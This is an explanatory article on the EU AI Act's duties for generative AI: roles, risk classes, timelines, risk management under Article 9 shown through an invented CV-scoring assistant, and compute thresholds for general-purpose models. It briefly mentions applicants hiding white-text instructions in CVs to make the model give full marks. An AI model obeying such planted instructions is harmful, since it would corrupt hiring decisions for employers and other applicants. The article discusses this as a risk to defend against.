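# Safeguards, risk assessment and audits for generative AI under the EU AI Act

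## How the AI Act sorts generative AI and when its duties apply

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It binds companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and organisations that use AI there. It is mostly a product law, like the EU's rules for toys or medical devices. Companies must meet set requirements before their products reach the European market, and authorities can order them to fix or withdraw products that fall short. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. In July 2026 legislators moved several of the dates and added new bans through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

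The Act has no separate chapter for generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The duties that apply to a chatbot or an image generator arise in several ways, and they often fall on more than one company.

### Models, systems and who answers for them

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is an essential component of a system, but it becomes a system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. This distinction comes from recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, repeats it in its published answers on the law. For example, one company might train a neural network that turns written descriptions into pictures. That network is a model, a large file of numbers with no text box or user accounts. If a second company pays for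 access to the model and builds a phone app around it, where people upload a photo and type the change they want, the app is an AI system.

The Act places duties on model makers only if their models are "general-purpose". Article 3 defines these as models that show significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and fit into many different products. The definition is loose, and a model that only generates images may not seem to qualify. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows for exceptions in both directions.

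The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, contains the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the example, the first company is the provider of the model and the app maker is the provider of the system. An advertising agency that makes campaign pictures with the app is a deployer. Someone who edits holiday photos with it is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A private user who abuses the app at home is also neither, so other law, including criminal law, has to deal with the abuse.

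One company can hold several roles. If a model's developer also launches an app built on it, the developer is the provider of both model and system, and duties may apply at both levels, as the law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models*. An app maker that retrains someone else's model can also become a model provider. As a guide, the European Commission says this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that level. A small firm that tunes an existing image model to produce one kind of picture will therefore rarely take on the model duties, though it is still the provider of any app it sells.

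Most of a provider's duties depend on "placing on the market", which means the first time a company supplies a system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A related term for systems, "putting into service", covers supply directly to a deployer for first use and a company's use of its own system. A free, open-source release can count as placing on the market. The European Commission considers that a company's internal use of a model it built can also count, at least where that use is essential to a service for customers in the EU or affects the rights of people there. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before the product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

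### The categories

The Act's strictest rule is Article 5, which bans selling or using AI for certain practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, or inferring employees' emotions at work other than for medical or safety reasons. Most of the original bans have little to do with generative AI, though a chatbot could plausibly break the bans on using manipulative techniques or exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. The July 2026 amendments added bans that directly concern generative AI. They cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks these bans if it builds a system to produce such material, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider has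 not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

Providers may sell high-risk systems only after meeting a long list of design, documentation and checking requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) set out two ways a system can fall into this category, both from Article 6. Under the first, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product regulated by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside check of the product. The second covers particular uses named in Annex III, across eight sensitive areas that include education, employment and law enforcement. Only the named uses count, so a chatbot that drafts press releases for a police force is not high-risk merely because the police use it. Even for a named use, a provider can conclude that its system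 poses no significant risk of harm, if it documents this assessment before sale and registers the system. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Whether a generative product is high-risk usually depends much more on the purpose its provider declares than on the power of the model inside. The same language model can be used in a recipe assistant, which is not high-risk, and in a tool that ranks job applicants, which is. A consumer image app ordinarily fits neither annex. But under Article 25, a company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system becomes the provider of that system and takes on all the provider's duties. The chatbot's original maker must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk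 system. That exception appears in the amended wording in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. It gives every maker of a general chatbot a good reason to write the exclusion into its terms.

Article 50 sets transparency duties that cover far more generative products than the high-risk rules do. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, with exceptions such as standard editing aids. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are roughly AI-made content that passes for a genuine record of real people or events.

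Articles 51 to 55 place duties only on providers of general-purpose models. They must all keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the large-scale dangers those models pose.

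Everything else is free of specific duties. When it drafted the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall in this last group. It describes the group as carrying no requirements at all, which is slightly too generous because every provider and deployer is expected under Article 4 to support its staff's understanding of AI. The 85% figure is also a poor guide to generative AI, because it predates the final law and covers all kinds of AI, including spam filters and stock-control software. A product that generates pictures or prose will nearly always be subject to at least the marking duty.

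A single product can fall under several of the Act's risk levels at once. The European Commission makes this clear for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. An agent must comply with the bans on manipulation and exploitation. It must also meet the high-risk requirements if its use is on the high-risk list, and the transparency requirements if it talks to people or generates content. The provider of the underlying model has its own duties. The photo app from the earlier example is simpler, but several sets of rules still apply. Its maker must mark the pictures and have safeguards good enough to keep the app outside the new ban on sexual deepfakes, while the company that trained the model is responsible for the documentation. Publishing the app as open source would change little, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk systems or those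 that fall under Article 5 or Article 50.

### When the duties start

The dates in the table follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended Articles 111 and 113.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
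| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50; the Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking the output of older systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
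| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

As of early December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the model duties apply, but the high-risk duties do not. The Annex III duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The postponement covers both the classification rule in Article 6 and the resulting requirements, so no generative product in Europe has to meet the high-risk requirements yet, whatever its use.

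The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models for their first year. During that time its AI Office, which supervises these models, relied on what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with the leading developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to impose fines, but it still tries dialogue first.

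### Products already on the market

New product rules often exempt products already on sale, which is known as grandfathering. The AI Act applies grandfathering differently to each category.

The bans in Article 5 apply to every system regardless of when it reached the market, so an app that undresses people in photographs became illegal in the EU on 2 December 2026 even if its maker launched it years earlier. In the European Commission's press release that day, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that "removing content after the harm is done" was not enough. The grace period for marking output ended on the same date, as the legal scholar Luiza Jarovsky observed in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Providers of systems launched before 2 August 2026 had four extra months to add the feature,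 while systems launched from that date onwards had to mark their output from the start.

The Act treats high-risk systems much more leniently. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union interprets this broadly in recital 39 of the amending regulation, so that one lawful sale of a single unit exempts all later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Postponing the start date has therefore also increased the number of systems that are exempt. A company that launches an applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers indefinitely without a conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. If the company intends the tool for public authorities, it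 has until August 2030 to comply.

How far this exemption protects generative products depends on the meaning of "significantly", because their makers update them constantly and often replace the underlying model. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reads it the same way. But Article 3 defines a substantial modification partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and a grandfathered system never had such an assessment. Replacing the underlying model would seem to count and changing the colour scheme would not, but many ordinary updates fall somewhere between the two.

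Under Article 111(3), which the July 2026 amendments did not change, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats every version that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training, which produces the base model) as a single model. A version released under a new name in 2026 may therefore still get the extra time if a model from the same run was on the market before 2 August 2025. Outsiders cannot always tell whether this is the case, because it may depend on training details that companies do not publish.

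People take four positions on how the AI Act should hold developers to safety. Some want companies to build safety in before they sell anything, as makers of lifts and medical devices must, and the high-risk duties follow this approach. Others argue that regulators should supervise general-purpose models themselves because such models have no single use to design for, which is the reasoning behind Articles 51 to 55. A third group doesn't trust developers to assess their own work and wants outsiders to do it. Many companies and some governments want lighter duties because they find the current ones too costly or too unclear to follow, and the Digital Omnibus partly met their demands.

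## The view that safety must be built in before sale: the high-risk duties

The argument for making companies build safety in before sale starts from the maker's knowledge of the product. A lift company knows how its brakes can fail and can change the design while changes are still cheap, but its customers cannot inspect the machinery. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the economic side of this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), proposing that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. His proposal concerns who pays after an accident, while EU product law goes further by requiring manufacturers of the more dangerous kinds of product to show that the design is safe enough before anyone can buy it.

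The European Commission's argument for doing the same with AI is mostly about evidence. In *AI Act*, a web page that introduces the law, the Commission says that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether the system has unfairly disadvantaged someone, for example in hiring, and the Commission considers the older laws insufficient. A rejected applicant does not see how the software scored the other applicants, so she has little evidence to take to court, even though EU law has banned discrimination in hiring for decades. The company that built the software can run thousands of CVs through it and compare the results. If it does this before launch, it can correct a fault before every employer that buys the product repeats it.

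The comparison with lifts is weaker for generative AI in one respect. A firm that builds on another company's language model cannot inspect the most important component of its product and had no say in the training data, so it may know much less about that product than a lift company knows about its lifts. The Act is meant to close this gap by requiring suppliers to share information.

An invented example shows how the duties work. A software firm with forty employees buys access to a large language model and builds an assistant for employers. The assistant compares each CV with a job description, writes a short summary and scores the applicant out of 100. Employers interview people who score 60 or more.

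### When a generative product is high-risk

The firm's description of the assistant largely determines its classification. Annex III lists AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and the firm sells its assistant for that purpose. The classification is the same even though a human recruiter takes the final decision. The Annex III part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives "evaluate" a broad meaning. It includes software that appreciably influences the choice, for instance by putting some applications ahead of others, even where recruiters can overrule it.

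A system on the list can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system is meant only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
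- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment

Meeting one of these conditions is enough, and according to the European Commission there is no separate test of how dangerous the system is. But the Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It does not accept that a system qualifies if it materially influences the outcome. The table gives some of the Commission's draft examples from recruitment.

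| Tool | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk | It does the central work of evaluation |
| Writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Writes job descriptions and chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk | Its choices affect applicants' chances |
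| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters search | Exempt | No material effect on selection |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Helps an applicant adapt a CV to a vacancy | Outside the list | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

For generative products, the difference can be small. The same language model could serve as either of the two tools for job descriptions, and a few words in its instructions might determine which. Summaries are harder to classify. A tool that only displays an applicant's work history may fall outside the list, but one that condenses a four-page CV into five sentences also determines what is left out. In an example about visa files, the Commission allows the exemption only if the software does not filter out or hide documents. By the same logic, a CV summariser would be hard to exempt if recruiters read nothing else.

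The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement. The CV assistant profiles applicants because it predicts how well each would suit a job. The firm could not avoid high-risk status by calling the score "preparatory". It also could not avoid that status by splitting the product into several small tools, each harmless on its own, because the European Commission treats components that together influence a decision as one system. The Commission applies the same rule to AI agents that work through linked actions.

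If a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the duties, it can order corrections and fine the provider.

The draft guidelines could also affect makers of general chatbots who never considered uses such as recruitment. In the part on general principles, the European Commission proposes that a system presented as suitable for all kinds of tasks will count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertisements show the chatbot ranking applicants. This interpretation is demanding because companies commonly market chatbots as useful for almost anything. If the final version keeps it, they will have to narrow their advertising or accept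 high-risk duties, even though most people use the product for ordinary tasks such as writing emails.

Fewer generative products are likely to become high-risk through Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The July 2026 amendments narrowed this route. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*, software used only for user assistance or convenience is no longer a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition would probably exclude a chatbot that explains an insulin pump's menus but include one that recommends doses.

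The Act required the Commission to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026. The draft appeared on 19 May and was open for comments until 23 July, according to the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission seems not to have adopted a final version by early December. The guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidance on the requirements for those systems and on how companies share responsibility under Article 25.

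### When a company puts someone else's product to a high-risk use

If a recruitment agency subscribes to a general chatbot instead of buying the firm's assistant, and sets it up to score applicants, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose. The agency then becomes the provider under Article 25, even though it wrote no software. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells one under its own name, though in the latter case a contract can allocate the duties differently.

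Article 25 does not say how much an employer must do to become a provider in this way. An agency that builds a permanent scoring tool from a chatbot has plainly changed the chatbot's purpose, but a manager who once pastes five CVs into one and asks which is best has arguably just used it badly. The uncertainty matters a great deal for small employers, who are unlikely to realise that they might need a risk management system.

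The chatbot's maker stops being the provider of that particular system, and the July 2026 amendments made its duty to help the agency more specific. As the European Commission's *Article 25*, a page in its online edition of the Act, sets out, the help must include, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
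- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

A failure mode is a characteristic way a system goes wrong. The maker might know that the chatbot gives the same CV different scores on different days, or that it understands Hungarian much worse than English. The agency could discover both problems itself, but probably only after months of testing.

The maker owes the agency none of this if it has clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system. This opt-out is arguably fair, since a company that never offered its chatbot for recruitment should not have to support every use that a customer invents. But the agency would still have to meet all the duties, and it would lack the knowledge that made it sensible to impose them on makers. In practice, it would need to find a more willing supplier.

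The software firm's legal position is different because it has been the provider of its assistant from the beginning and bought a model, not a finished product. Article 25(4) requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to have a written agreement covering the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The July amendments added "AI model" to the list of supplies, so the language model is now expressly included. Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one for chatbot makers. It exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

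The firm has little bargaining power, so it may get little from such an agreement. Large model suppliers tend to offer standard terms, and Article 25(4) does not specify what happens if those terms offer too little help. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but companies would not have to use them. The supply chain may also be longer than the Act provides for. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, describes AI supply chains as often more complex and dynamic than the roles written into the law. For instance, the firm might reach the model through a cloud company or use a version that a third company has retrained, and then no single supplier could answer all its questions.

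### Managing risk under Article 9

Article 9 requires every provider of a high-risk system to set up a risk management system and run it for as long as the product exists. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis written while the Act was still a draft, calls Article 9 the law's key provision on risk management. Much of Article 9's wording closely follows the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, from the same online edition of the Act.

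The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use it as intended. For the CV assistant, the obvious risk is discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. The assistant also poses privacy risks because it processes personal histories. If employers will use it to choose apprentices, the provider must consider how it might affect people under 18. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If most large employers screened applicants with the same language model, one person might receive the same unfair rejection from all of them. The provider could do little about that by itself, so the problem may fall outside its duties.

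Next, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Busy recruiters may never open a CV that scores below 60, even if the instructions tell them to. An employer may use the assistant for CVs in Polish when the provider has tested it only in English and German. Applicants may hide instructions in white text on their CVs to make the model award full marks.

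To estimate the risk, the firm in this example measures how often the assistant rejects qualified applicants. Before testing, it sets two limits: the assistant may reject at most 10% of qualified applicants of either sex, and the rates for men and women may differ by at most 3 percentage points. A panel of experienced recruiters reads old CVs from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with the names removed, and judges 600 of the men and 400 of the women to be qualified. The assistant then scores the same CVs. It rejects 8% of the qualified men and 18% of the qualified women. The firm examines the rejections and finds that the model marks people down for career breaks and part-time work, which are more common among the women.

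Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate risks revealed by data collected after sale. A new product has no such data yet, but the firm will have to return to this step once employers start using the assistant.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally inform and, where appropriate, train the people who will use the system. A warning therefore cannot replace a feasible design change. The firm could not sell the first version with a note advising employers to be careful with women's CVs. It changes the software so that the model no longer sees employment dates and checks each job requirement separately. As a control, the assistant sends everyone who scores between 50 and 60 to a recruiter, who has to open the full CV before rejecting the person. The firm also tells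 employers which languages it has tested and trains recruiters not to treat the score as a final decision.

Article 9 is unclear about whether providers must take measures against risks from misuse. Article 9(2) requires measures against risks identified under the intended use, and that requirement does not mention misuse. But Article 9(5), which sets the order of measures, refers to all the risks identified and evaluated in the earlier steps. A cautious provider would apply the measures to misuse as well.

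A provider must test the product before it goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Setting the thresholds in advance prevents the provider from seeing the results first and then deciding they are good enough. The firm repeats its test on a fresh set of CVs with the same numbers of qualified men and women.

| | Qualified men rejected | Qualified women rejected | Gap |
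|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set in advance | 10% | 10% | 3 points |
| First test | 48 of 600 (8%) | 72 of 400 (18%) | 10 points |
| Test after the redesign | 42 of 600 (7%) | 36 of 400 (9%) | 2 points |

The redesigned assistant passes, but the samples are small enough that the true gap could be as large as 5.5 points (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To show with the same confidence that the gap is below 3 points, the firm would need more than 5,000 qualified applicants of each sex, assuming the rejection rates stayed the same. Article 9 does not specify how certain a provider must be, so a small firm could meet its own threshold partly by luck, while a stricter firm with the same product could fail.

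The last step is to judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all the measures. It must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. The assistant still rejects 78 of the 1,000 qualified applicants in the second test, and it may treat other groups worse than it treats women. Article 9 does not say what level of risk is acceptable or who should decide. The provider decides initially, and for a recruitment tool it also carries out the conformity assessment.

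### The other requirements before sale

Risk management is central to a larger set of requirements, most of which are meant to let someone else later check or correct the provider's work. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the Act's original articles on documentation, logs, instructions, oversight, accuracy and quality management in *EU AI Act* (2024). The July 2026 amendments changed these articles mainly by easing the paperwork for smaller companies.

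Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. The firm can do this for its test CVs and any data it uses to adjust the model, but not for the vast amount of text on which the supplier originally trained the model. The Act does not make clear how far the firm is responsible for that text.

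To check for bias by comparing error rates between ethnic groups, the firm needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, but EU data protection law severely restricts the use of such information. The July amendments added Article 4a, which permits its use where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendments, the provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once the bias has been corrected. Legislators intended the permission to apply before the high-risk duties start, so that providers could prepare. The original Act had a version of it for high-risk providers, and the new article extends it to deployers and to makers of other AI systems.

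Article 11 requires technical documentation before launch, in enough detail for authorities to judge whether the system complies. The firm's file would include the test results and the limits it set beforehand. With forty employees, the firm could probably use a simplified form that the Commission must now produce for smaller companies. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it runs. If an applicant later complains, these logs should help show which version of the assistant produced her score.

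Under Article 13, employers must receive instructions for use that state what the system can do, how accurate it is and when it may cause harm. The firm would have to disclose that it has tested the system in only two languages. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The rule for scores between 50 and 60 is one response to this bias, but it would achieve little if recruiters rejected each CV after looking at it for two seconds.

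Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to make a model fail. For the CV assistant, that means catching instructions hidden in white text. Products that meet the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also count as meeting those of Article 15, subject to the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions.

Finally, Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for designing and testing the product, managing data, dealing with authorities and assigning responsibility to named staff. The amended text makes the procedures proportionate to the provider's size, but a small provider must still achieve the level of protection the Act requires. For the firm, the system might include a rule that nobody can release a new version until a particular person has checked the test results.

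These articles give little detail on how to do any of this. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method has to justify that method itself. A standard on testing for bias would be especially valuable to the firm, because it could replace limits the firm set itself with accepted ones, but the standards are late.

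### Duties after the sale

Article 72 requires providers to plan how they will monitor a product in use, and to collect and analyse data about its performance throughout its life. This matters more for generative products than for lifts, because generative products change so often. If the model supplier releases an update, the assistant may score the same CVs differently, and the firm's earlier test results will no longer apply to the product on sale. The firm would need advance notice of updates from its supplier, and would have to repeat its tests for each one.

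Monitoring can also reveal risks that nobody thought to test for. The firm might ask employers to read a random sample of rejected CVs and report any mistakes. Suppose several hospitals report that the assistant rejected qualified nurses because it did not recognise the names of foreign diplomas. The firm must then evaluate the new risk under Article 9, change the design if it can, and test again. An employer that does not read the sample, or does not report what it finds, leaves the firm without this information.

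Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they occurred. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the nurses' rejections could qualify if they amounted to illegal discrimination. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in most cases within 15 days of learning about the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

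These deadlines work better for a sudden event, such as an explosion, than for a harm that appears only as a statistical pattern. Each nurse's rejection looks ordinary on its own, and the firm may recognise discrimination only when it compares hundreds of cases. It could plausibly argue that it became "aware" when it finished that comparison, which gives a careless firm a reason to delay the comparison.

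### What counts as an acceptable risk to rights?

The main objection to this approach is that its methods come from physical safety. Engineers can estimate how often a lift's brakes will fail and how many people would be hurt, but there is no agreed unit for measuring harm to dignity, privacy or equal treatment. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue in *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights* (2025) that product safety and fundamental rights fit together badly. A lawyer who regards equal treatment as a right would find it strange to say that a company may violate it at an acceptable rate.

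The firm's choice of measure for the CV assistant is a decision about fairness. The firm compared how often the assistant rejects qualified men and qualified women, and found a gap of 2 percentage points. It could have compared the share of all men and all women who pass. If the assistant also wrongly accepts 10% of the unqualified applicants of each sex, it passes about 60% of the men and 42% of the women. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The women's rate here is about 71% of the men's, so the assistant would fail that test while passing the firm's own. The firm could close the gap in pass rates by lowering the pass mark for women, but it would then treat men and women with identical CVs differently, which is hard to reconcile with equality law. Both calculations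 also rely on the panel's view of who is qualified, which may be biased.

The parallel with medical devices also fails on who benefits. EU law on medical devices requires manufacturers to weigh the risks against the benefits to the patient, who largely bears the risks too. Article 9 has no such requirement. If the firm weighed them anyway, it would find that employers receive most of the benefit, in saved time, while applicants bear most of the risk and had no part in choosing the software.

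Supporters of the product-safety approach can answer some of this criticism. Physical safety also involves value judgements. No calculation shows how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for cheaper cars, yet regulators still set limits. EU equality law already gives courts a way to decide whether a practice that disadvantages one group is sufficiently justified, although it sets no general percentage threshold. That law still applies, so an employer cannot defend illegal discrimination by pointing to its risk file. The European Commission also stresses that other EU and national laws can restrict the use of an AI system whatever its classification.

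The best reply is that the Act makes providers look for risks and record what they find. Without Article 9, the firm might never have compared men with women, and might have put the version that rejected 18% of the qualified women on sale. If the firm records a limit in advance, an authority has something definite to dispute, even if the limit is arbitrary.

This reply is convincing about large and obvious failures, which probably matter most, but much less so about close cases, because the firm chose the measure, the limit and the panel, and it earns nothing until it judges the result acceptable. The Act also requires some deployers to make a separate assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. According to the introductory note in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur Parl and Council*, these are public authorities that use high-risk systems and companies that use them to assess creditworthiness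 or price insurance. A private employer that buys the CV assistant would not ordinarily have to do so, which leaves the firm's own file as the only assessment of this kind that the Act requires before the first applicant receives a score.

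## The view that the underlying model must be supervised: duties for general-purpose models

The firm that sells the CV assistant can measure how its product treats women, but it is unlikely to find out whether the underlying language model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. It has no reason to test for that, and neither does a company that builds a recipe assistant on the same model. The high-risk duties depend on a product's intended purpose, and a recipe assistant is not intended for cyberattacks.

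Supporters of model-level rules start from this gap. Some dangers come from what a model can do, whatever purpose its customers sell it for. A model that repairs software well can usually also find weaknesses in other people's software, and a criminal could use that ability through any of the thousands of products that contain the model. Most of the companies behind those products lack the expertise to find the problem, and they cannot change how the model was trained. The developer can remove certain material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, which benefits every product that uses the new version. Calabresi's principle that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply would therefore place the cost of these dangers on the developer.

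Other dangers can arise even if the model is never built into a product. A thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the developer's servers, or the developer could lose control of a model that only its own researchers use. Rules for products such as chatbots and recruitment tools would not address either danger.

Model duties cannot replace product duties, though. The developer does not know who will use its model to rank nurses, so it cannot judge whether the ranking is fair. The Act therefore imposes both kinds of duty. Since July 2026, the AI Office has generally supervised both when the same company makes the model and the product. The exceptions in the amended Article 75, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, include AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure.

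### Which models count

Two thresholds determine a developer's duties. The lower one is 10²³ operations used in training, the Commission's rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Under Recital 98 of the Act, that size is a sign of generality. A model that can only transcribe speech, sharpen photographs or compose songs is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as much computation.

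The Act itself sets the upper threshold, in Article 51. A model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and is therefore classed as having systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users.

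For many language models, a developer can estimate the training computation from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

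| Parameters | Training tokens | Calculation | Operations | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2 trillion | 6 × (2×10¹⁰) × (2×10¹²) | 2.4×10²³ | General-purpose |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³) | 3.6×10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |

The smaller model is above the lower threshold but at only about 1/42 of the upper threshold of 10²⁵. Its developer would have to train it on more than 83 trillion tokens to reach the upper threshold.

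The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Developers of other models can multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed they achieve. The European Commission gives the example of an image generator with one billion parameters that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and averages half of that, the total is about 1.1×10²³ operations, just over the lower threshold. On chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, also averaging half, the 400-billion-parameter model would need about 20 million chip-hours, or twelve weeks on 10,000 chips.

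### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the upper threshold of 10²⁵ or learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate their training compute before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in this estimate. A developer that calculates 8×10²⁴ could therefore turn out to be slightly over the threshold, and it has to keep counting compute during training and afterwards.

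In its notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its most promising evidence is actual or forecast benchmark results that place the model well behind the most advanced models. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with dangerous capabilities and good filters still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. They end if the Commission accepts it, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

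### Open-source and modified models

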